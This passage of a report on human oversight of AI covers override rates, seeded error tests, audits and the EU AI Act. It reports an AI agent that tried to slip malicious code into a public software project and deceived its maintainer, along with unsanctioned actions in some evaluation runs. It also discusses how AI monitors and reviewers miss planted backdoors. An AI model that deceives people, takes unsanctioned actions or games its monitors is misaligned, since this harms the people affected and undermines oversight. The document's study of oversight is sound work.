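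Airlines responded with crew resource management, training that teaches captains to invite challenges and junior crew to make them. In 2008, O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations of the training and found large improvements in attitudes and behaviour. They had much less evidence that it prevented accidents, which are too rare for most studies to measure.

Factories are a more direct comparison, because workers there stop a machine instead of contradicting a superior. On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker who sees a problem can pull a cord. This first calls a team leader, and the line stops only if they can't fix the problem before the car leaves that section. A mistaken pull causes very little disruption, so workers can pull the cord on slight evidence.

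When Toyota took over management of a closed General Motors plant in California in 1984, it introduced this system and rehired much of the old workforce. Quality improved greatly. But Toyota also changed the training, the organisation of teams and relations with the union, so nobody can say how much the cord contributed.

Research on psychological safety, the shared belief that a team won't punish people for speaking up, suggests the same. Amy Edmondson's 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company found that teams with more psychological safety were more likely to discuss mistakes and ask for help. The study was correlational, and teams that perform well may find it easier to be open. In an earlier study of eight hospital units, Edmondson found that better-led units recorded more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. Similarly, the hospital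 department with the most complaints about its AI may not have the worst AI.

None of this research tested people overseeing AI. It probably carries over best when stopping the AI means challenging a person. A radiologist who corrects one draft contradicts only software, but if she asks the hospital to suspend the system, she is telling her managers that they bought a bad product and will have to do without it. The research carries over less well to someone who works alone. Uber encouraged its drivers to report colleagues who broke the rules, but after it removed the second person from the car, no colleague was there to see a driver break them.

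### Blame without control

People can also be punished for failures they could do little to prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the system and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest human operator.

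One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor core, so the operators relied on the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. More than a third of the core melted.

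Newspapers blamed human error. The operators' decision did make the accident much worse, as Elish accepts, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged filter that set off the accident. The case also shows that more power to override doesn't always make a system safer, since the operators used theirs to turn off the equipment that would have helped.

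The idea only partly fits the Uber driver. Fortune (2019) reported that prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The driver, who was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages, not the television show. Either way, she had some control, because she had a brake and enough time to use it.

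But the NTSB also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and faulted Uber's risk assessment, driver supervision and safety culture. Yet only the driver was criminally punished. Even if she deserved it, her punishment may have done little to make Uber's next test safer.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the US research institute Data & Society, argues that users of AI agents are heading for the same position. It finds that developers and policymakers often rely on users for safety but don't give them the authority or resources to supervise agents properly. Users get pause buttons, approval prompts and undo options, but little help in deciding when to use them.

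Passi and Singh give the example of a system in which five agents answered a simple question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. A user who had to read them all before trusting the answer would have gained little over looking it up.

The researchers did their own fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By luck, the result was close enough to the correct answer to pass the test, and the researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached it. The output gave them no reason to stop the agent, so a pause button would not have helped.

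These examples are stronger evidence that agents are hard to supervise than that users are blamed for agents' failures. The laboratory's researchers were testing the agents, and had the expertise and time to examine them afterwards. An office worker using a similar agent to prepare a budget may have neither. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign oversight only when they also provide the time, training, authority and expertise to do it, and that they share responsibility for failures instead of leaving it with the user.

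### Reasons to intervene

An overseer can have enough authority to intervene but no particular reason to use it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that each participant made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay.

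About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw those of a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

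Participants followed the discriminatory AI just as often as the fair one. They were free to reject its advice and knew what was wrong with it, but their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination.

The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Participants had said beforehand which kinds of applicant they favoured, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. Their choices reflected these preferences to the same degree with or without an AI. So some participants used their power to override a fair recommendation in order to discriminate, like the racist admissions officer whom Sterz and colleagues imagined.

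Money may explain part of the result. Participants earned more if the person they hired did more sums, or if the borrower repaid more, and lost nothing by discriminating. The generic models were also more accurate on the researchers' data, at about 91–92% compared with 84.5% for the fair ones, so following the discriminatory advice may have paid better. (Gaudeul and colleagues caution that they didn't check the models on separate data.)

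In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. Only 13 volunteers took part in these sessions, and the stakes in the experiment were a few euros. But a real bank employee with a manager and a sales target would presumably feel more pressure to serve the company's interests.

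The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) calls for clear rules on overriding AI and for giving decision-makers data on their own biases. Clear override rules would help an employee who wants to be fair but thinks her job forbids it. They would do less to change the behavior of an employee who prefers the discriminatory result, and an employer could identify that employee only by examining her decisions.

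### Pressure from the system itself

Pressure on an overseer usually comes from managers, colleagues or customers, but it can also come from an AI agent. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It had given them internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used deception to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

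The maintainer was in a much stronger position than Uber's driver or Knight's technicians. A proposed change to such a project has no effect until somebody approves it, so the maintainer could stop this one by doing nothing. Reviewing changes is also a maintainer's job, so the maintainer was clearly allowed to refuse.

One refusal isn't enough to estimate how often reviewers would resist this kind of pressure. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. A project could rely less on one person's resolve by requiring a second approval from someone the agent hasn't contacted.

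AISI also had to stop its own system. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Within about an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the evaluation runs and isolated the machines involved, without waiting to find out which runs were at fault. When they later reviewed all 122 runs of the challenge, they found unsanctioned actions in 10. Stopping everything meant losing some test results, which was a small loss compared with the serious harm outsiders might have suffered.

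The quick halt came late, though. The agents' unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July and went unnoticed for three days because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI found no evidence that the behaviour caused real-world harm, and has since begun to introduce this kind of monitoring.

### Halting a release

Companies can also halt a system before the public uses it. For example, a developer could stop a planned release if it found, a month beforehand, that its new model deceives users more often than the last one did and falls short of the company's safety standards.

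The developer has the means and the permission to stop the release, but it also needs to be willing to give up or delay revenue while its competitors keep releasing models. Setting the standards before the test results come in should help, because the safety team can then point to a failed test instead of a general sense of unease.

But a company that sets the standards, runs the tests and makes the decision can relax the standards when a halt would be expensive. And shelving a release doesn't by itself stop the company's own staff from using the model.

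Outsiders can't easily judge whether such a halt was necessary, because the public never used the model. Even if the halt prevented serious harm, the company can measure only the sales it lost, which may make the next halt harder to defend.

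## Measuring and auditing an overseer

An organisation can easily prove that it has appointed an overseer for an AI system. It is much harder to prove that the overseer catches the system's errors, because the organisation's ordinary records show what the overseer did but not which outputs were wrong.

### Why an override rate proves little

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of the AI's outputs that the overseer rejects or changes. Suppose the AI at each of three hospitals drafts 1,000 reports, and each hospital's radiologist rejects 30 of them:

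| Radiologist | Wrong reports | Wrong reports rejected | Sound reports rejected | Override rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 30 | 30 | 0 | 3% | 100% |
| Rejects at random | 30 | About 1 | About 29 | 3% | 3% |
| Catches only glaring errors | 100 | 30 | 0 | 3% | 30% |

An auditor who saw only the override rates would think the three hospitals equally safe. If p is the error prevalence, h the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the override rate is:

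R = ph + (1 − p)f

The hospital knows R, but many combinations of the other three numbers give the same 3%. If the rate later falls to 1%, the hospital can't tell from the rate alone whether the AI has improved or the radiologist has stopped reading.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to build and test software, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero isn't reviewing. That claim is too strong when the operator has seen only a small number of outputs. If 1% of outputs are wrong, there is a 37% chance that 100 outputs contain no errors. An operator who has gone 1,000 outputs without an override has almost certainly let errors through, but even a careful reviewer will miss many errors that are rare and hard to see.

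High agreement between people and a system is similarly hard to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. The officers could have been scrutinising a good algorithm closely or not scrutinising it at all. Overseers may also agree because they have no choice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers could formally change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above.

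*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high override rate doesn't prove oversight is good. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes a related point about OpenAI's figures on how often people had to intervene in coding agents' work. An engineer might intervene because she understood the code and saw a flaw, or she might never understand it and just keep sending it back until it passed its tests.

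Override records are much more useful if somebody also checks whether the decisions were right. A second radiologist who re-read the 30 reports each radiologist rejected could identify the one who rejects at random, because about 29 of that radiologist's rejected reports would be sound. But she couldn't tell the perfect radiologist from the one who catches only glaring errors, since both rejected 30 wrong reports. To do that, she would also have to re-read some approved reports. At the third hospital, 70 of the 970 approved reports are wrong, so a random sample of 100 would contain about seven wrong reports.

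*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies keep such records for the research and development their AI systems do. For each output, a company would note whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects were found, how serious they were, and whether they were found during review, before the work went live, or afterwards. A defect found after a person approved the work counts as a miss, but the records leave out defects that nobody finds.

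Checking an overseer by re-reading approved work also takes more work when errors are rare. If one approved report in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing no errors. The hospital would learn almost nothing about its radiologist from such a sample, so it needs to test the radiologist on reports it already knows are wrong.

### What to log and what to test

Dissanayake and colleagues found that the programmers they studied were often confident in code with hidden defects. They distinguish three things that researchers measure when studying oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully someone thinks she has checked, which a questionnaire can record. Behavioural oversight is what she visibly did to check, such as running an extra test. Effective oversight is whether she found and dealt with a known error.

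Software can log behaviour all day at little cost, but measuring effective oversight usually takes a test. Some things remain a matter of inference however good the logs and tests are. The table applies this to the conditions for good oversight, drawing partly on the indicators that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests:

| Condition | What a log can record | What needs a test | What people can only infer | How to game the measure |
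|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Length of shift, breaks, images opened | Catch rate on seeded errors, early and late in the shift | Whether her mind was on the case | Open every image without studying it |
| Alert load | Alerts per shift, repeats, seconds before dismissal | Share of alerts that are real, from a recheck of a sample | Whether she dismissed an alert by habit | Switch off useful alerts along with useless ones |
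| Time | Minutes per review, length of the queue | How long a careful review takes | Whether she spent the time reviewing | Leave files open while doing something else |
| Expertise | Training, unaided practice | Hits and false alarms on cases with known answers, without the AI | Whether she would recognise a new kind of error | Use easy cases or practise on the test itself |
| Independence | Her answer before and after seeing the AI's | Accuracy where the AI is wrong, with and without its answer | Why she changed her mind | Record a token first answer |
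| Authority | Overrides, requests to halt, what followed each | A halt drill | Whether she would halt the system at great expense | Announce the drill in advance |
| Intentions | Pay, targets, reprimands after overrides | Whether she treats matched cases alike | What she wants | Behave well only during tests |

Review time is the easiest of these measures to collect, but also one of the easiest to misread. If a radiologist spends six minutes on half of her reports and five seconds on the rest, her average is about three minutes, which looks careful. A better measure is the share of reviews that took less time than it takes to open the images. But if she knows the hospital tracks review time, she can inflate it by leaving the file open while she does something else.

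A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much work its reviewers will have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews over 10,000 tasks.

Precision, the share of alerts that flag real errors, is worth tracking but is a bad target, because a hospital can raise it by showing radiologists only the alerts it is surest of. The hospital should report precision alongside the share of known errors that triggered an alert.

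A competence test is best done without the AI, on cases with known answers, some sound and some containing errors. It measures whether a radiologist can find an error when she looks properly, while a seeded test measures whether she finds errors planted in her normal work. If she catches 90% of errors in the competence test and 50% in the seeded test, the hospital should look at her workload or her deference to the AI, because more training in reading scans probably won't help.

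A halt drill tests whether an overseer can stop the system and knows when she should. The organisation sets up a copy of the system and shows her the signs of a fault without telling her to halt it. It then measures how long she takes to decide and how long the system takes to stop. The stopping time matters because queued orders can keep going out even when the stop button works. A drill might have revealed beforehand that nobody at Knight Capital had a rule for disconnecting the system.

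Drills and tests need to be isolated from the live system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if an audit's test result can change the live system, the test becomes an incident. It also holds that a rejection should directly change what the system can do next, so any audit should include rejecting an action and checking whether the system takes it anyway. But an overseer loses nothing by halting a copy of the system, so even a perfect drill is weak evidence that she would halt the real one if doing so cost millions.

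### Threat image projection

Airports have the best-established seeded tests. Real bombs and guns are so rare in luggage that a security officer could work for years without seeing one, so nobody can tell how well she would do. Many countries therefore require threat image projection, in which software merges a stored X-ray image of a weapon with the image of a real passenger's bag. The officer sees the result among ordinary bags, decides whether to raise the alarm, and then learns at once whether she caught or missed a planted image.

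The software calculates each officer's hit rate, which is the share of planted images she caught. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that at many airports, under EU rules, officers who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a separate test before they return to screening.

A hospital could do the same with AI-drafted reports:

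1. Collect errors that the AI has really made, and put some of them into otherwise normal reports.
2. Slip each seeded report into the radiologist's queue at a random time, in the same format as the others.
3. Block the seeded report from reaching the ward or the patient's record, whatever she decides.
4. Record whether she rejects it and whether she identifies the actual error.
5. Tell her the result soon afterwards and put the correct report in its place.
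6. Count her rejections of sound reports over the same period.

The third step is the one that protects patients. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts had a similar safeguard.

The last step is there because a skilled reader and one who rejects everything can both have a high hit rate. Airports can easily spot an officer who raises the alarm over every bag, since almost no real bags contain weapons and so nearly all her alarms over real bags are false.

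AI outputs are wrong more often than bags contain bombs, so the hospital needs one more step. If it knows her catch rate from the seeds and has estimated the error prevalence by rechecking a random sample of drafts, it can rearrange the formula for the override rate:

f = (R − ph) / (1 − p)

A radiologist who rejects 13.5% of drafts, catches 80% of planted errors and works with an AI that is wrong 5% of the time has a false-alarm rate of (0.135 − 0.04) / 0.95, or 10%. Her 13.5% override rate is nearly useless on its own, but with the other two figures the hospital can calculate her sensitivity and criterion. The calculation assumes that she catches real errors as often as planted ones.

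### How many seeds are enough

A radiologist whose true catch rate is only 75% still has about a 6% chance of catching all of her first ten seeds, so a perfect score on ten seeds doesn't rule out a rate that low.

In general, someone with a catch rate of h has a probability of hⁿ of catching n seeds in a row. To conclude with 95% confidence that her catch rate is at least h, the hospital needs a run so long that a worse overseer would have at most a 5% chance of completing it:

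hⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(h)

For a catch rate of 90%, n comes to 28.4, so she has to catch 29 seeds without a miss. For 99% she has to catch 299. A longer test can allow for some misses:

| Catch rate to establish | Seeds needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

(The hospital has to choose the length of the test beforehand. If it adds seeds after each miss until the numbers look good, the 95% no longer holds.)

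At one seed per working day, 29 seeds take about six weeks and 299 take more than a year. By then the supplier may well have replaced the AI with a version that makes different errors. So a hospital can realistically establish that an individual radiologist catches nine errors in ten, but it can rarely establish that she catches 99 in 100.

Short tests also fail many good overseers. Someone who catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 seeded errors. If she fails, her catch rate may still be above 90%, but the hospital hasn't proved it. Letting people retake the test until they pass makes a pass much weaker evidence. Over ten attempts, someone with a catch rate of exactly 90% has about a 38% chance of at least one perfect score.

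Pooling results gives a department a large sample faster. Ten radiologists with 30 seeds each produce 300 results in the time one of them takes to produce 30. Anthropic's experiment used only one seed per person, which measures the group well but doesn't measure any individual. An average of 90% could mean that everyone misses one error in ten, or that nine people catch every error and the tenth approves everything.

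The seeded errors must also differ from one another. If a radiologist knows that a draft can mention a kidney the patient no longer has, 29 drafts with that mistake are closer to one test than to 29.

### Realism, suspicion and unfamiliar errors

Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 airport officers rate 600 planted images from one European airport, where officers caught 88% of such images on average. The researchers had deliberately included extra missed images. After they corrected for this, the raters considered 34% of planted images unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object or float at an odd angle. Others were in places no terrorist would choose, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

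Officers found 65% of the images of loose items in trays unrealistic, compared with 8% of those of weapons planted in bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate on planted images probably overstates how many real weapons officers would catch, because odd-looking images are easier to spot. They still consider it useful for comparing officers, since those who do better on planted images also do better on a certification test. Likewise, an employer can trust a seeded test's ranking of its overseers more than the exact percentages it gives.

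Seeded AI outputs could have the same weakness. If a hospital's staff write the false sentences themselves, a radiologist may notice the change of style before she notices the medical error. It is better to use the AI's own mistakes, because they have its usual fluent wording.

Knowing about seeds may also change how people work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this with students who looked for a letter T among Ls. In its first experiment, 102 people did 250 ordinary searches, a tenth of which contained a T. They found more of the Ts when the researchers added 50 searches with known targets and feedback, either in a block or spread throughout. A later experiment suggests that this happened because targets seemed more common, not because of the feedback alone.

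That improves safety but complicates measurement. Suppose five of 1,000 reports are wrong and the hospital adds ten seeds, which triples the number of errors. By the earlier formula for the best criterion, a radiologist with a d' of 2.12 who wants to make as few mistakes as possible would catch 8% of errors without the seeds and 18% with them. The test would accurately measure her performance while it runs but overstate how many errors she catches after it stops. The obvious answer is to seed permanently at a steady rate and treat the extra alertness as part of the benefit. A short burst of seeds before an inspection would show the inspector a higher detection rate than the hospital normally achieves.

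The most serious weakness is that people can only plant errors they have thought of. In the second letter experiment, people looked for either a T or an O, and the seeds helped mainly with whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. In an eye-tracking experiment, seeds drew people's gaze towards items resembling the planted target but did not make them inspect more items overall. Planting only missed fractures may therefore make a radiologist better at finding missed fractures but no better at finding other errors.

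If 80% of an AI's errors are of familiar kinds, and an overseer catches 95% of those and 40% of the rest, her overall catch rate is 84%. A test with only familiar errors would put it at 95%. The gap will grow if a new version of the AI makes fewer familiar errors and more unfamiliar ones.

A larger sample can't fix this, because testing staff on 299 familiar errors shows no more about how well they catch unfamiliar ones than testing them on 29. A hospital can reduce the problem by using errors that someone missed and that were discovered later, for example when a patient returned in worse condition. It can also ask people who haven't seen the existing planted errors to invent new ones, and stop using planted errors once staff know them. The test will still only cover errors that someone has noticed or imagined.

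### What EU law requires

*Article 14* of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. The Act does not set a catch rate or a length for reviews, and it does not require seeded tests.

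For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If EU or national lawmakers consider this rule disproportionate, they can waive it for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles touch on most of the conditions for effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues observe that the power to override or stop the system matches their idea of causal power, and that correct interpretation matches epistemic access.

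Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them from the original general start date of 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as software that sorts CVs or scores creditworthiness (European Commission, *AI Act* overview), and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The radiologist's drafting software would probably belong to the later group if it is a medical device that needs outside certification.

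If a system's type and model are already on the market by the relevant date, the system generally does not have to meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly. Some overseers may therefore work with exempt systems well after 2028.

Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards meant to tell suppliers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. In the regulation as of July 2026, lawmakers described the standards as delayed and asked the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time. In the meantime, some national bodies have issued their own advice, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI agency.

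The July regulation also weakened the duty to train staff in the use of AI. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff were sufficiently AI-literate, but now they must only take measures to support AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. A certificate of attendance was never good evidence that someone could catch errors, and auditors now have even less reason to rely on one.

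Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing, unless a contract requires it, the law authorises it or they consent. Whether a decision is "solely" automated depends on how much a human actually contributed, but Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the required level of involvement is still unclear.

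In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score could itself count as an automated decision if the final decision on a loan depended decisively on it, even though a bank employee had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under data-protection law.

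A bank could have trouble proving that its employees really decide on applications rather than just follow an automated score. A high rate of agreement with the score wouldn't settle the question, but a seeded test might, in which the bank shows employees fictional applications with deliberately wrong scores. If they followed the wrong scores as readily as the right ones, it would be hard to argue that they contributed much.

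### Why compliance is hard to test

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways of testing compliance with Article 14. An auditor could work through a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had training, whether she has been told about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could have overseers monitor the system and measure how many errors they catch.

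The checklist is easy to complete, but a hospital could tick every box and still have a radiologist who catches no errors. Adding items about her skills, the length of her shifts and so on doesn't solve this, because there would always be more to add. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2022 study by Green that compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers. It found that people generally couldn't do what the policies required. An organisation could therefore pass a checklist based on such a policy even if its overseer couldn't do the job.

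Checklists are still useful for finding problems before anyone starts recruiting overseers. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with staff at an Italian bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for developers of hiring software. Applying the questions to software built on another company's AI model showed that the developer might be unable to get the technical information it needed to answer them.

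Measuring performance gives much better evidence, but Langer and colleagues point out that it is expensive and requires people trained to run experiments. The results from one hospital may not apply to another. Nobody has established how often to repeat the test, or whether a software update or a new member of staff invalidates the old results. Langer and colleagues suggest that auditors begin with a checklist and run an experiment if the answers aren't clear enough. But a hospital with poor oversight might still have clear answers on paper, so it would be safer to do at least a few seeded tests everywhere.

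Some requirements are hard to test even with ample resources. "Awareness" of automation bias, for example, is a state of mind, and a radiologist who can define the bias perfectly may still accept the AI's next mistake. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since an organisation can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best available.

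Laux and Ruschemeier believe the awareness rule is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they can't find a good explanation in the legislative history for why it names only automation bias. They also see a mismatch, because the supplier has to make overseers aware of the bias, but the organisation that uses the system controls much of what causes it, such as heavy workloads and poor training. A supplier could decide that a warning in the manual is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it isn't, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

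The rule might also lead suppliers to overcorrect. If they expect trouble only when people trust the AI too much, they could design systems that encourage overseers to reject sound outputs.

Proving in court that automation bias caused a particular bad decision would be difficult. A radiologist who approves an AI report that misses a tumour may have deferred to the AI, or she may have missed the tumour even without it. Evidence of bias has to come from many decisions, and re-enacting them as an experiment afterwards would be slow and costly. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely mainly on psychologists who examine the working conditions and records, including time stamps that might reveal inattention.

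This argument is good for single decisions but weaker for a whole oversight arrangement. A hospital can measure how much wrong AI answers mislead its radiologists, before anyone sues, by planting wrong answers among real ones and having similar radiologists read the same scans without the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier agree that testing each arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would require anything so expensive. They propose instead that the technical standards refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements can change with the evidence.

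Their other difficulty, which is harder to overcome, is that calling a decision wrong requires knowing the right answer, and for fairness there may not be an agreed one. In an example they take from earlier work, a supplier of hiring software treats it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the overseer gets a warning. But selecting one more woman would have erased the gap, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on such percentages. If the overseer approves the list, nobody can score that decision as right or wrong without first settling what fairness requires.

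### Outside audits

An organisation could game its own tests in many of the ways described above, which is a reason to involve outsiders. The EDPS recommends regular external audits that examine how often overseers depend on the system's answer, at what point they see it, whether the screen and alerts help them, and whether their training and workplace encourage them to disagree.

It also lists 12 false assumptions about oversight, which would make a good starting point for an auditor. Two concern the technology. People assume that a system will meet only the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand unusual cases over to a person.

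Seven of the assumptions concern how people and systems work together. Organisations assume that automation doesn't influence human judgement, that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it, that the supervisor has the authority to override it, and that the supervisor has the practical means to do so. They also assume that a person and a machine together do better than either alone, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a poor system. The remaining three assumptions are that overseers know what to do, can do it and have the right intentions.

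IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. IBM relied on doctors to catch these errors, but many lacked the time or understanding to challenge the system. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers used scores that estimated the risk of serious violence between partners, reportedly without enough training to interpret them. An auditor could have discovered this quickly by asking a few judges what a given score meant.

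An audit also has to cover the outputs that no overseer sees. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) puts the share of AI agents' activity that reaches dedicated human safety review at less than 0.01%. It proposes planting flaws, such as a backdoor in a code change, across all the agents' activity and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers.

The share of planted flaws that a company catches can be much lower than its reviewers' own score. Suppose monitors pass 60% of planted flaws to human reviewers, who catch 90% of those. The company then catches only 54% of the flaws. If it planted flaws only in the reviewers' queue, it would measure the 90% but miss the fact that monitors fail to pass on 40%.

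*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* compares its proposal to the rules for medical laboratories, which face sanctions unless they test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. AI companies have begun to accept some outside scrutiny. METR, an independent evaluation group, reported in October 2026 on its test of how OpenAI monitors its agents, and several companies are due to hire outside auditors under a White House accord signed in September 2026.

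How much an audit can establish about human reviewers depends on what the auditor is allowed to do. If she receives only a summary of the company's own tests, she can't tell whether it planted easy flaws, warned the reviewers or left out a month of poor results. She should be able to choose the flaws and the dates, and to read the records of how reviewers handled them. Because this lets an outsider place faulty code or false reports in a working system, she and the company also need to agree on how to remove all of them afterwards.

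## What changes as AI systems become more capable

A test of an overseer measures how well she catches the current AI's errors. The next version will make different errors, and probably fewer. Automation researchers have argued for more than 40 years that such improvements can make the overseer's job harder.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Designers often regarded human operators as unreliable and tried to remove them from the system. But the designers could automate only the tasks they knew how to automate, so the operators were left with an arbitrary set of tasks, mainly watching the computer and taking over when it failed.

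To take over control of a plant, operators need manual skill, which fades through disuse, and knowledge of what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but operators who take over in an emergency don't have that time to prepare.

A deeper problem with monitoring is that the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its work. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them. He can only judge at "some meta-level" whether they look acceptable. A radiologist is in this position if an AI predicts cancer from patterns in a scan that she can't see.

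A good control system can also hide a fault. If a pipe leaks slowly, the computer may compensate by opening a valve a little further each hour, so the readings stay normal until the valve can't open any more. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. An AI that writes equally fluent reports from clear and blurred scans can fail without the reader noticing.

Bainbridge's remedies all have drawbacks. A computer could make its decisions by methods and at a speed that operators can follow, but this may be less efficient. Alarms can watch for rare faults, but somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

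Operators also can't rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted them to practise general problem-solving. She thought the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training because they hardly ever need a person to step in. After ten years without a failure, an organisation would understandably resist paying for that training.

### Whether better automation fails harder

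Human-factors researchers call a later version of this idea the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls farther. More automation should improve results while the automation works and worsen them when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means "degree of automation").

A 2014 meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each comparing systems that automated more or less of a task. More automation was associated with better routine performance, with an average rank correlation of 0.51. Nine of the experiments also measured how people performed when the automation failed and they had to work by hand. In those conditions, more automation was associated with worse performance, with an average correlation of −0.34. The harm was greater when the automation chose what to do about the information as well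 as analysing it.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) doubted that this applied to complex work. They had expert operators do realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator and didn't find the predicted trade-off. In another reply, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether experiments can predict performance in complex systems at all. Wickens and colleagues answered that the simulator study wasn't a proper test of the effect.

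Neither side has settled the matter. Most of the 18 experiments included students, and too few included experts to show whether experts escape the effect. The experiments also varied how much of the job the machine did, which is different from how accurate it was. Their results therefore apply fairly directly to a hospital that lets its AI send reports as well as draft them, but much less to one whose AI still only drafts reports and gets better at it.

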